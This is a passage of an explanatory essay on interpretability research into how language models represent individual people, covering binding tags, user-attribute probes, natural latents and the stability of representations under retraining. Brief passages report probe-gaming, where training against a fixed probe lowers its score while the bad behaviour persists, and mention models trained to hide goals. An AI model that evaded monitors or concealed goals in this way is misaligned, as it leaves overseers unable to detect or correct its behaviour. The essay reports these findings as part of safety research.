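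A model can also be given an attribute and asked for the person, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, for questions like this, models gather the information about a pair at its last member, here "pie". By layers 16 to 18, the final token of the prompt carries the information needed to find the answer.

What a person believes is harder to represent than what she has, because two people can believe different things about one cup. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories to test this. In one of them, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other is doing. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it. From experiments on Llama-3-70B,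 with further tests on two other models, they concluded that the model works as follows:

1. It tags each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At each drink, it stores copies of the tags of the character and container that go with it.
3. At the end of the question, it uses the tags for Carla and the cup to find the drink with matching copies. This yields only a tag, "second drink".
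4. It uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with new drinks and the order of the characters and containers reversed, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then transplanted the activations at the final token from the second story into the original story. If the activations contained a drink, the model should have answered "tea". When they transplanted activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. At those layers, the activations carried the instruction to use the first drink. After layer 56, the same transplant produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

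If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to attribute her knowledge to him. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses that tag to retrieve information about the person being watched. With only two characters in each story, they couldn't establish exactly what that information was.

Prakash and colleagues call the tag in the question a pointer in the programmer's sense, because it leads to a location in the text, whereas Wentworth's pointers are supposed to lead to something in the world. They tested only stories whose questions the models had answered correctly, mostly with one simple structure, although they also found the mechanism in a second set of stories. They cite a 2024 study in which simple probes could decode different characters' beliefs from the models' representations, and changing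 those representations greatly affected the models' answers. If the same mechanism handles what the carer writes about Ana, it would presumably handle a made-up resident just as well.

### The user

A chatbot can infer a good deal about a user who never gives a name. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for these inferences in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They used language models to generate 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained a probe on the last token's activations.

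They trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's own message, without the added words, and used each set to push the model's answers in opposite directions. For example, they asked the model how to style one's hair for a formal event, once with a push towards "male" and once towards "female". An intervention succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which answer was which. Each attribute had 30 questions, and guessing would succeed about half the time.

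| Measure | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of the second probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Successful pushes with the first probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Successful pushes with the second probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first probes were slightly better at reading the user's attributes, but the second changed the answers more reliably, so the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for controlling it. One unexpected effect was that, after a push towards low socioeconomic status, the model stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and generated a claim that there weren't any.

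Chen and colleagues then showed the probes' readings to 19 people as they chatted with the model. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right for 70.4 per cent of the men's attributes and 58.6 per cent of the women's. Wrong readings often still matched the model's behaviour. One man saw that the model had classified him as a woman, and it was recommending dresses to him. High accuracy can hide the difference between finding the variable that guides the model's advice and that variable being right about the user. In his case, the probe had found the variable, but its value was wrong.

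Invented conversations may also have made the problem too easy. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for probes trained on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other prompts of that kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. For instance, a direction that responds when a user states her income may have little to do with how the model infers income from the way she writes.

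Their own method avoids labels for real users. It takes two frozen copies of a model and gives the conversation to only one of them. It compresses that copy's activations into 128 numbers, transforms them, and adds the result to the activations of the second copy, which receives only a multiple-choice question about the user. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as a model that has received the conversation. The 128 numbers are the second copy's only source of information about the user beyond the question itself.

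Using these numbers, Holmov and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about a chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time. Pushing the original activations changed it 21 per cent of the time, and random pushes 13 per cent. But the same interventions also changed the answers about the other twelve attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. The model's representations of the user's attributes evidently overlap, so correcting the model about Ana's education might also alter what it assumes about her politics.

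About 20 per cent of the representation varied with the user. The rest was the same for everyone and amounted to a default person who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. More recent systems also seem to rely on inferences about the user. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is and rarely mention it.

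Even an accurate profile like this doesn't identify anyone. The thirteen attributes have about 2.8 million possible combinations, so even if the world's eight billion people were spread evenly among them, nearly 3,000 people would share each one. Several of the attributes, such as the user's mood, can also change within a minute. "The user" is whoever is typing. If the carer hands Ana the tablet and she writes "I'm cold", the system has to detect that "I" now means someone else before it can determine whose room to heat.

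### Sense, reference and the person meant

Paperno's account of these results starts from a distinction by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover this. Frege called the planet the *reference* of both phrases, and the way each phrase presents it that phrase's *sense*. Paperno argues that language models carry information about words, senses and references, and that researchers can recover all three from the residual stream.

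He counts the Golden Gate Bridge entry as evidence about sense, although there is only one such bridge. His evidence about reference includes the tags that keep Alice and Bob apart. He compares these tags to the linguist Irene Heim's file cards. In Heim's account, a listener starts a card for each individual in a conversation and adds new information to it. On this reading, a feature for a famous person would be a way of presenting that person, and Ana's tag would be nearer to a reference. But the tag refers to Ana only within one text. She could have a different tag in another conversation, where her original tag could refer to Ruth.

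With Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt, Paperno also tested whether models that take both images and text represent sense and reference separately. The models saw scenes with two or three coloured shapes and answered questions such as whether the red circle was left or right of the blue square. The researchers could reverse the correct answer in two ways. They could swap the shapes, which changes the facts about the referents, or ask instead where the square was relative to the circle, which changes only the description.

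They found one set of directions for where each named object was and another for its role in the question. To isolate position, they subtracted the average activation for each kind of object, such as red circles, leaving only the part that varied with location. At its most effective, changing this part at an object's name reversed the model's answer 75 to 94 per cent of the time, far more often than changes along random directions or the wrong axis. Pushing against the role direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than an equal push along an unrelated direction. Position and role can therefore vary independently, at least for simple shapes in three models of modest size.

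The models' ordinary answers were weaker. LLaVA answered 66 per cent of questions correctly from a written description of the scene, but it was consistent on only 36 per cent of the pairs in which the shapes had swapped places. So a system that correctly reports that Ana is by the window may fail to update its answer when she and Ruth swap chairs.

Position is a fact about a referent, and it doesn't say which individual the referent is. In these experiments, the picture settled that. For a living person, names, descriptions and faces can all come apart from the individual:

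| Situation | Feature for the name "Ana" | Feature for Ana's face | Pointer to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new resident is also called Ana | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The carer writes "the lady in room 6", where Ana lives | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Ana's sister visits, and looks just like her | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The problem is harder to see with famous people, because most text that mentions Michael Jordan refers to the basketball player. There is also an eminent computer scientist called Michael Jordan, and a feature for recognised names could be active on both. Some combination of features might still give the right answer in every row. Researchers could test this by adapting to one individual the method Paperno and his colleagues used for shapes, changing the person and the description one at a time.

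Paperno leaves open whether a model chooses a referent before choosing how to describe it. The model might choose the referent first, as older language-generation programs did, choose both together, or produce a likely description and leave the referent to be whatever fits. In the last case, the model would have no separate variable for the person when it writes about her, and a search for one would find only the description.

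Hardly any of this research concerns the boundary between a person and everything else. A binding tag connects Alice to France and Carla to a cup of coffee, and it would presumably connect Ana to her hip, her hearing aid and her room in the same way. The carer's instructions may depend on which of these are part of Ana, since replacing her hip requires much fuller consent from her than replacing a chair in her room.

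## When a person variable is guaranteed to carry over to another model

Suppose researchers have found the combination of activations that stands for Ana in a care home's AI system, and then the home buys a newer system. The old combination doesn't identify her in the new network. The researchers can search again, but first they would like to know whether the new network must contain a variable for Ana. Good predictions don't guarantee that it does, because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine observed, two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a variable in one model must be recoverable from another.

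### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two modellers, Alice and Bob. Let Alice be the carer and Bob the new system. They assign the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those observations with different latents, A and B. Each latent has to account for everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. For Bob it has the same form as the blanket condition:

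P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

Given B, X₁ and X₂ have to be independent only in Bob's own model, even if the world contains connections that he has missed.

The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that someone could work out the latent from either observation alone:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, because any patch of the frame shows it. A *natural latent* is redundant in this way, and once its value is known, distant parts of the system are also independent of each other. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one part provide no information about those in a distant part.

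The theorem rests on a simpler result, that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose A is redundant, so that either observation alone determines it, and B mediates. If Bob knew B but was still unsure about A, he could learn A from X₁, and that would give him new information about X₂. But because B mediates, X₁ gives him no new information about X₂ once he knows B. So B must already determine A.

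So if Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives her this assurance. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. He could also use X₂. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob will use, so hers has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem has to assume that her latent mediates. As a reader of the web version of *Natural Latents* explained, Alice could otherwise choose a constant, which is a function of everything and contains no information.

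The converse also shows that the guarantee may be weak in practice. If Bob's latent is the raw image of a face, Ana's identity is a function of it only in the sense that a good face recogniser could extract it. The theorem proves that some function exists, but not that it is simple or that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell do have an informal reason to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with limited capacity between its inputs and its predictions would tend to pass it along. It is also the most information that can be recovered from every observation, so a system that must keep working when the microphone fails would tend to track it.

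### The bound when the conditions hold only roughly

Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Bob knows B, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about A that either observation leaves on its own. Then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from two ordinary inequalities:

H(A | B) ≤ I(A ; X₁ | B) + H(A | X₁)

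I(A ; X₁ | B) ≤ I(X₁ ; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₂)

The upper inequality limits Bob's uncertainty about A to what he would learn about A from X₁ plus the uncertainty that would remain once X₁ is known. The lower inequality limits what he would learn from X₁ to the remaining dependence between X₁ and X₂ plus the uncertainty about A that would remain once X₂ is known. Substituting the lower inequality into the upper one gives the bound, where the mediation error comes from Bob's latent and the redundancy errors come from Alice's.

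### Ana or Ruth

Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are gases, dice and coins, so this case about persons is invented. Either Ana or Ruth is in a room, with equal probability. A camera photographs her face and a microphone records her voice. Each identifies the right woman 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

Who is present mediates exactly between the photograph and the recording, because once someone knows that it is Ana, even a misleading photograph gives them no information about the recording. The person's identity is also nearly redundant, since one observation reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. If the new system's latents fully explain why faces and voices go together, they leave at most 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits of uncertainty about who is there. The best guess from those latents would then be wrong at most about 8 per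 cent of the time.

More evidence helps a great deal if it is grouped sensibly. Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so they treat a thousand rolls of a die as two batches of five hundred. If ten cues to Ana's identity, each with an independent 1 per cent error, were split into two groups of five, either group alone would leave only about 0.00008 bits of uncertainty about who she is.

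Independence is a strong assumption, though, and even a cold can break it. Suppose each woman has a cold three days in ten during a bad winter. A cold reddens the face seven times in ten and roughens the voice seven times in ten, independently, and nothing else has either effect. A red face then makes a hoarse voice more likely, even when we already know the woman is Ana.

| Latent | Connection left unexplained, in bits | Uncertainty left by one observation, in bits |
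|---|---|---|
| Who is present | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Who is present, and whether she has a cold | 0 | 0.49 |

Neither latent is close to natural. The larger one explains everything, but nobody can read it reliably from a face alone, because three colds in ten leave the face unchanged.

This matters less than it seems to, because the mediation error in the bound is Bob's. If the new system's latents cover colds as well as identities, they still determine who is present to within 0.16 bits. As a reader of the web version pointed out, it is enough in general for the human's latent to be redundant and the AI's to mediate. The carer's theory of what links Ana's face to her voice can therefore be very incomplete. If the new system's latents leave out colds too, the bound loosens to 0.40 bits.

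Because of the cold, health is no longer guaranteed to carry over to another model. If Bob used the face image as his latent, he would still have 0.40 of the original 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the woman had a cold.

### Identity and character

Even without colds, the variable for who is present is only approximately natural. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects the problem to information theory from the 1970s and shows how fragile the exact version is. Suppose one person sees a fair bit and another sees a copy that had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random bit. The two bits share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the two people can't compute anything informative on which they are certain to agree.

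Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how small the errors can be together. It measures redundancy by the *remainder*, the amount that a second observation would still reveal about the latent to someone who had seen the first. For any latent and any two observations,

I(A ; X₁ | X₂) + I(A ; X₂ | X₁) = I(A ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁ ; X₂) + I(X₁ ; X₂ | A)

The left side is the sum of the two remainders. The right side is the information the latent carries about the observations, minus the information the observations share, plus the connection between them that the latent fails to explain. In the room without colds, the total is 0.98 − 0.86 + 0 = 0.12 bits, split equally between the two observations. A 1975 result by Aaron Wyner implies that no complete explanation of these two observations carries less information about them than who is present does, so none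 has a smaller total remainder.

The results are worse for quantities that vary smoothly. When two measurements follow bell curves and are almost identical, a complete explanation leaves a remainder of nearly half a bit per measurement. Accepting some error of each kind makes both errors about a fifth of a bit. The remainder disappears only when the measurements are exactly identical.

Character is probably more like a smooth quantity than a choice between two women. Suppose Ana has some fixed probability of waiting calmly when lunch is late. The day carer sees her in one long series of episodes and the night carer in another. If patience is the only thing connecting the two series, it mediates exactly. But adding the night carer's notes to the day carer's doubles the evidence, which halves the variance of the estimate, and that is worth

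½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

The half-bit remains no matter how long the carers watch. It is modest in practice, since pooling the notes would narrow the likely range for Ana's patience by about 30 per cent.

A cruder description of Ana's character carries over much better. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and ask whether heads or tails was more common in a batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing a second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the first. For Ana, the similar question is whether she usually waits calmly. With 100 episodes in each series, the uncertainty would be roughly three times as large, and nearly all of it would come from people who are calm about half the time. The episodes also need to be far enough apart. A toothache on Monday could affect both lunch and dinner, so her behavior at one would help predict her behavior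 at the other, even for someone who already knew her character perfectly.

### Which facts about a person could be natural

Which variables count as natural latents depends on how far apart in time the observations are. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems that keep one part of their state and scramble the rest if they run for long enough. The part that lasts is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. Two recordings of Ana a minute apart share her cardigan, her mood and her cold. Recordings a year apart probably share none of these, but they share her face, her bad hip and the building she lives in. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide up the observations, but it gives no way to choose the division that isolates a person.

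Several person variables can be checked against the two conditions. The conclusions follow from the definitions and ordinary facts about bodies, not from experiments.

| Candidate | Observations | Can one read it from each alone? | Does it explain all they share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her genome | Two tissue samples | Almost completely | No, since age, diet and infections affect both |
| Her identity | Her face and her voice | Nearly always, if she has no twin | Only if health, mood and so on are also known |
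| Whether she is usually patient | Two well-separated sets of episodes | Usually | Only in part, since the degree of her patience matters too |
| How much pain she is in | Her face and her voice | Often not | No |
| The state of her skin and senses | Her insides and her surroundings | No | Yes, if they form a good blanket |

The genome is by far the most redundant item. A single cell from an old woman may differ from the sequence she inherited in a thousand or more places, each taking over 30 bits to specify, but these differences mostly average out in a sample of many cells. A system that fully explained why two of her tissue samples resemble each other would have to contain her genome in some form. But a genome doesn't identify one person, because identical twins share one and transplant recipients carry cells with a donor's.

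Pain is the most troubling case because it is closest to what the carer asked the system to look after. The reader who noted that redundancy and mediation can belong to different modellers also thought that humans often care about things typical sensors don't determine. If Ana hides her pain well, neither her face nor her voice reveals it. The new system might still represent her pain, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

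Ana's boundary has the opposite fault. A Markov blanket between her and her surroundings mediates by definition. To be natural, its whole state would also have to be readable from the room alone and from her organs and memories alone, but it can't be read from either. A person has many blankets, as Clark argued, so Bob could use a different one, and Alice's need not be a function of his. The outline of Ana's body does somewhat better, because cameras on opposite sides of the room could each estimate most of it. Neither camera could determine whether the outline should include her hearing aid.

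### When the new model predicts better

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations, but people usually replace a model to get better predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had already found that approximate agreement isn't enough. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, they imagine a cable that carries a million random bits. One modeller is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

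The two models are close in the sense that about 50 bits of evidence, very few compared with a million, would convert either modeller to the other's view. Yet one modeller's natural latent is the entire message, while the other's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Some readers doubted that this was a defect, because a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole subject, and perhaps it should. One also thought that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses, with a separate latent for each, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture. The doubt seems right about the cable. It would also be right about a care home where the old system assumed that the face on the hall camera and the voice on the intercom came from the same room. If the new system has learned that they come from different buildings, the variable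 for "the person seen and heard" ought to disappear.

Wentworth and Lorell still looked for a repair. They redraw each observation at random, given the others, and use the redrawn set as the latent. For the cable, the two modellers' new latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the modellers disagree by only about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. Wentworth and Lorell call the construction's general bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. In the comments on the web version, they add that the theory does tolerate approximate agreement when it is built on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that short programs can express.

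Recognising people may be a favourable case. The carer hardly ever confuses Ana with Ruth, so a better system's predictions about which face goes with which voice can differ little from hers. Their predictions of the exact pixels and sound waves would differ much more. Coarser observations, such as "the face looks like Ana's" and "the voice sounds like Ana's", would avoid this problem because both models give them nearly the same probabilities. But these observations require a face recogniser and a voice recogniser, and whoever trained those had to have already pointed to Ana.

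Retraining often changes how much data comes from each setting. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and its errors don't change when the proportions shift slightly, then it is also approximately natural within each distribution. Suppose 90 per cent of the recordings of Ana come from the home and 10 per cent from a hospital. The error in the hospital is then at most ten times the overall error. For a setting that supplies one recording in a thousand, the limit is a thousand times the overall error, so the theorem guarantees little about the rare situations in which people might most want the variable to hold.

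### Looking for natural latents in data

A person variable in a real network will include irrelevant detail. Suppose the latent encodes who is present and the result of a private coin flip. Neither the face nor the voice reveals the flip, so the latent fails the redundancy condition used so far. It meets a weaker condition, which requires only that the second observation add no information about the latent once the first is known. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the weaker condition stochastic and those that meet the stronger one deterministic.

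Stochastic natural latents are easier to detect than deterministic ones. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), researchers can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Ana's face, voice and way of walking might form such a trio if each identified her reliably and they had nothing else in common. The post claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error, so researchers who found a trio could extract a deterministic latent from it.

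Alfred and Jeremy worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it, and published a new proof, *Redux*, in August 2026. A commenter there points out that the deterministic latent must be allowed to explain the connection slightly less well than the stochastic one does. If it has to explain the connection exactly as well, its redundancy error can be disproportionately larger than the original error. Given the flaw in the earlier proof, it would be sensible to wait for outside checks before relying on the new one.

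*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect a neural network's internals with a human's model, and discusses the pointers problem as one reason to want this. But in the comments on the 2025 paper, a reply to a question about safety applications said that anyone applying the theory directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused". One difficulty is that a language model's observations are text, so X₁ and X₂ might be two letters about Ana. A natural latent over the letters would include which resident they describe, even if the letters came from a novel.

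## How stable these variables are under retraining, fine-tuning and scaling

The care home's supplier could replace its system by training the existing network a little further, training the same design again from scratch, building a bigger version, or switching to another design. Even when the translatability theorem guarantees that the new network has enough information to identify Ana, the researchers' old pointer may no longer pick her out. Researchers have measured how each kind of change affects a network's internal variables, but mostly for variables that don't represent people.

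Apparently nobody has followed the representation of one named person through a whole training run, or from a small model to a large one. In the closest study, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons that stand for famous people and places. They then checked whether these neurons still stood for the same people and places after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

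### Famous people after instruction tuning

Yona and colleagues used 200 well-known names, 48 of which they classed as people. They gave the model Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded the activity of every neuron at the last token of the name. They then ranked the neurons by

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is how far a neuron's activity is from its usual level, in standard deviations. A neuron that averages 6 with a spread of 1 scores 36, while one that averages 6 with a spread of 3 scores 12. The formula therefore favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently to one name.

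Reversing the top neuron's activity tested whether it mattered. Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12 per cent of its normal level but hardly changed its recall of facts about Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, including 26 of the 48 for people.

The search then found the same top neuron in the instruction-tuned model for 190 of the 200 names, so at least 38 of the 48 people kept their neuron. This is the best evidence so far that a pointer to an individual can survive retraining, but instruction tuning is an easy test. It adjusts the finished network, so neuron 10,941 in layer 2 is still recognisably the same neuron afterwards. There is no reason to expect a network trained from scratch to represent Obama in the same place.

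Yona and colleagues could usually find a candidate neuron in other models, but often couldn't show that it had any effect. In one test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the candidate neurons, up to five per name, to see whether the model could answer as if it had read the name.

| Model | Names whose neuron passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, names whose neurons restored recall |
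|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The other models may spread the same knowledge over many neurons, which this method would miss. Either way, a method that finds the representation of Obama in one family of models can't be relied on to find it in another.

It is also unclear whether these neurons stand for individuals. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" lead to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and "Paris" leads to a single neuron in several scripts, which suggests that the neurons represent more than a string of letters. But "Helen of Troy" shares its top neuron with "Troy", and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. The 48 "people" include Thor, Apollo and bare first names such as David and Peter. Part of what survived tuning was therefore a way of recognising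 names. Ana presumably has no such neuron, because she isn't famous.

### Entity tracking and old probes after fine-tuning

The mechanism that tracks who has what in a text seems to survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compared a language model with several versions of it that had received further training, some of it on mathematics. Mostly the same circuit, or set of connected components, tracked entities in all of them by following the position of the correct entity. The fine-tuned versions were better at the task because they handled this positional information better. When run in the fine-tuned versions, the original model's circuit alone outperformed the whole original model.

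This is encouraging for the tags that keep Ana apart from Ruth, although those tags last only as long as the conversation.

Probes trained on a base model often still work after fine-tuning, too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using activations from the base version of Mistral-7B, then applied them to the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, the base-model probe was right 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version. On statements about inventors, the base-model probe did better, at 90.2 per cent against 87.9.

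A probe can stay accurate even if the direction it reads has moved. Suppose two groups of activations are four standard deviations apart, and the noise is the same in every direction. A probe pointing straight from one group to the other is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If retraining rotates the true direction by 45 degrees, the groups are still cos 45° = 71 per cent as far apart along the old probe's direction, and the probe is right about 92 per cent of the time. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined this situation with probes for harmful requests, in reasoning models made by distillation, which is training on another model's outputs.

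The same paper's survey of earlier work lists some exceptions. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically reconstruct the chat version's activations 7 to 8 per cent worse, and their features activate in somewhat different patterns. For one small Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder worked badly. Directions found in models trained to hide a goal carried over to models with different hidden goals, but only when the models shared a base model.

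How well a probe transfers also depends on where in the text one reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text before and after post-training (instruction tuning and the training that follows it). It measured performance in d′, the number of standard deviations separating the groups. At tokens within the text, moving a probe from one version of the model to the other lowered d′ by no more than 0.15 on average at any depth. For two groups two standard deviations apart, this would lower accuracy from 84 to 82 per cent. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partially, and for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper passages transfer was close to zero. An update could therefore leave the information about Ana intact where the carer mentions her but change how the model uses it in its reply.

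Some probes that seem to detect persons may detect only the words they use. Chen and colleagues' probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status had accuracies above 0.9. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted these attributes from the wording of the same invented conversations alone. This worked almost as well as the probes Chen and colleagues used for reading the attributes, and better than all four probes they used for steering. If such a probe still works after retraining, that might only be because the new model also keeps track of which words the user wrote. The paper adds that the model may still have a real representation of its user. Chen and colleagues' success in changing the model's advice is separate evidence that it does.

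Retraining is most dangerous to a pointer when the pointer supplies the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that if developers train a model to lower a fixed probe's score for some bad behaviour, its representations can shift so that the score falls but the behaviour remains. A system rewarded whenever a fixed probe reads "Ana is comfortable" could go wrong in much the same way as Wentworth's system that was rewarded when he pushed a button. The paper also tests probes that developers keep updating as the model changes, and probes they retrain from scratch after every update.

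### Snapshots from a single training run

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four character traits through 17 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the model OLMo-3-7B. Here a persona is a way the model itself behaves, such as being evil or humorous, not a person in the world. To find the direction for a trait, they took the average activation over responses that showed the trait and subtracted the average over responses that didn't.

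Usable directions appeared after as little as 0.22 per cent of pretraining, though the one for humour was still weak at the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but adding them to the finished chatbot still produced the traits. This is partly expected, because moving the activations along an early direction also moves them about 0.3 times as far along the final one. In a second model, Apertus-8B, however, directions for "evil" taken from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on the chat version.

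The meaning of "evil" also shifted early in OLMo's training, as the responses used to define the trait came to include more sadism (harm done for pleasure). A variable for Ana could likewise stay findable while gradually coming to include slightly different things, such as her family or her room. Testing only whether the old direction still had some effect would not reveal this change.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that a probe's design affects how well it works on later checkpoints. The probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One kind, trained on early checkpoints, scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

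A model's recall of facts about people also takes time to stabilize. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B on facts whose answers were names of people or places. The right person's name was among the ten most likely answers fairly early in training, but it took much longer to become the most likely. Because the study measured answers and not activations, it can't show whether the representation of the person changed or only the model's ability to use it.

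### Features gained and lost

A *crosscoder* looks for changes without labels by learning one dictionary for two models at once. For activations h in models A and B,

hᴬ ≈ a₁d₁ᴬ + a₂d₂ᴬ + … and hᴮ ≈ a₁d₁ᴮ + a₂d₂ᴮ + …

The two models share the activity levels a, but each has its own directions d. If an entry's direction has a reasonable length in both models, both have that feature. If its length shrinks to zero in model B, the feature apparently exists only in A.

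An apparent loss can be false, because the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse can reduce a weak feature's recorded contribution to zero. In the simplest case, suppose a feature contributes c to one model's activations, and the crosscoder records a contribution x, with a penalty of λ per unit of x. Training minimises (c − x)² + λx, which gives x = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 1, a feature for Ana that contributes 2 in the old model and 0.4 in the new one is recorded as 1.5 and 0. Someone reading the results would wrongly conclude that the new model had lost the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) deals with distortions caused by this sort of penalty.

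Other changes have made the method more useful. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that belong to only one model. It compares a Qwen model with a Llama model and finds a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints from one training run and uses each feature's effect on task performance to classify it as emerging, persisting or vanishing.

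Neither paper counts how many features for people appear or disappear. An update about one resident is also the kind of change that crosscoders handle worst. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning makes only a narrow change. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. It found the directions responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models, some of which had learned invented facts, and did about as well as methods that don't use a learned dictionary.

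### A new random seed

Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired up the dictionary entries and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means they were at most about 45 degrees apart. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. In one of about 33,000 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and across nine seeds about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other dictionary, including many with clear meanings.

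Llama 3 was the same in both runs and only the dictionary changed, so this finding is about dictionaries rather than language models. Failing to find last year's "Ana" feature in this year's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost it.

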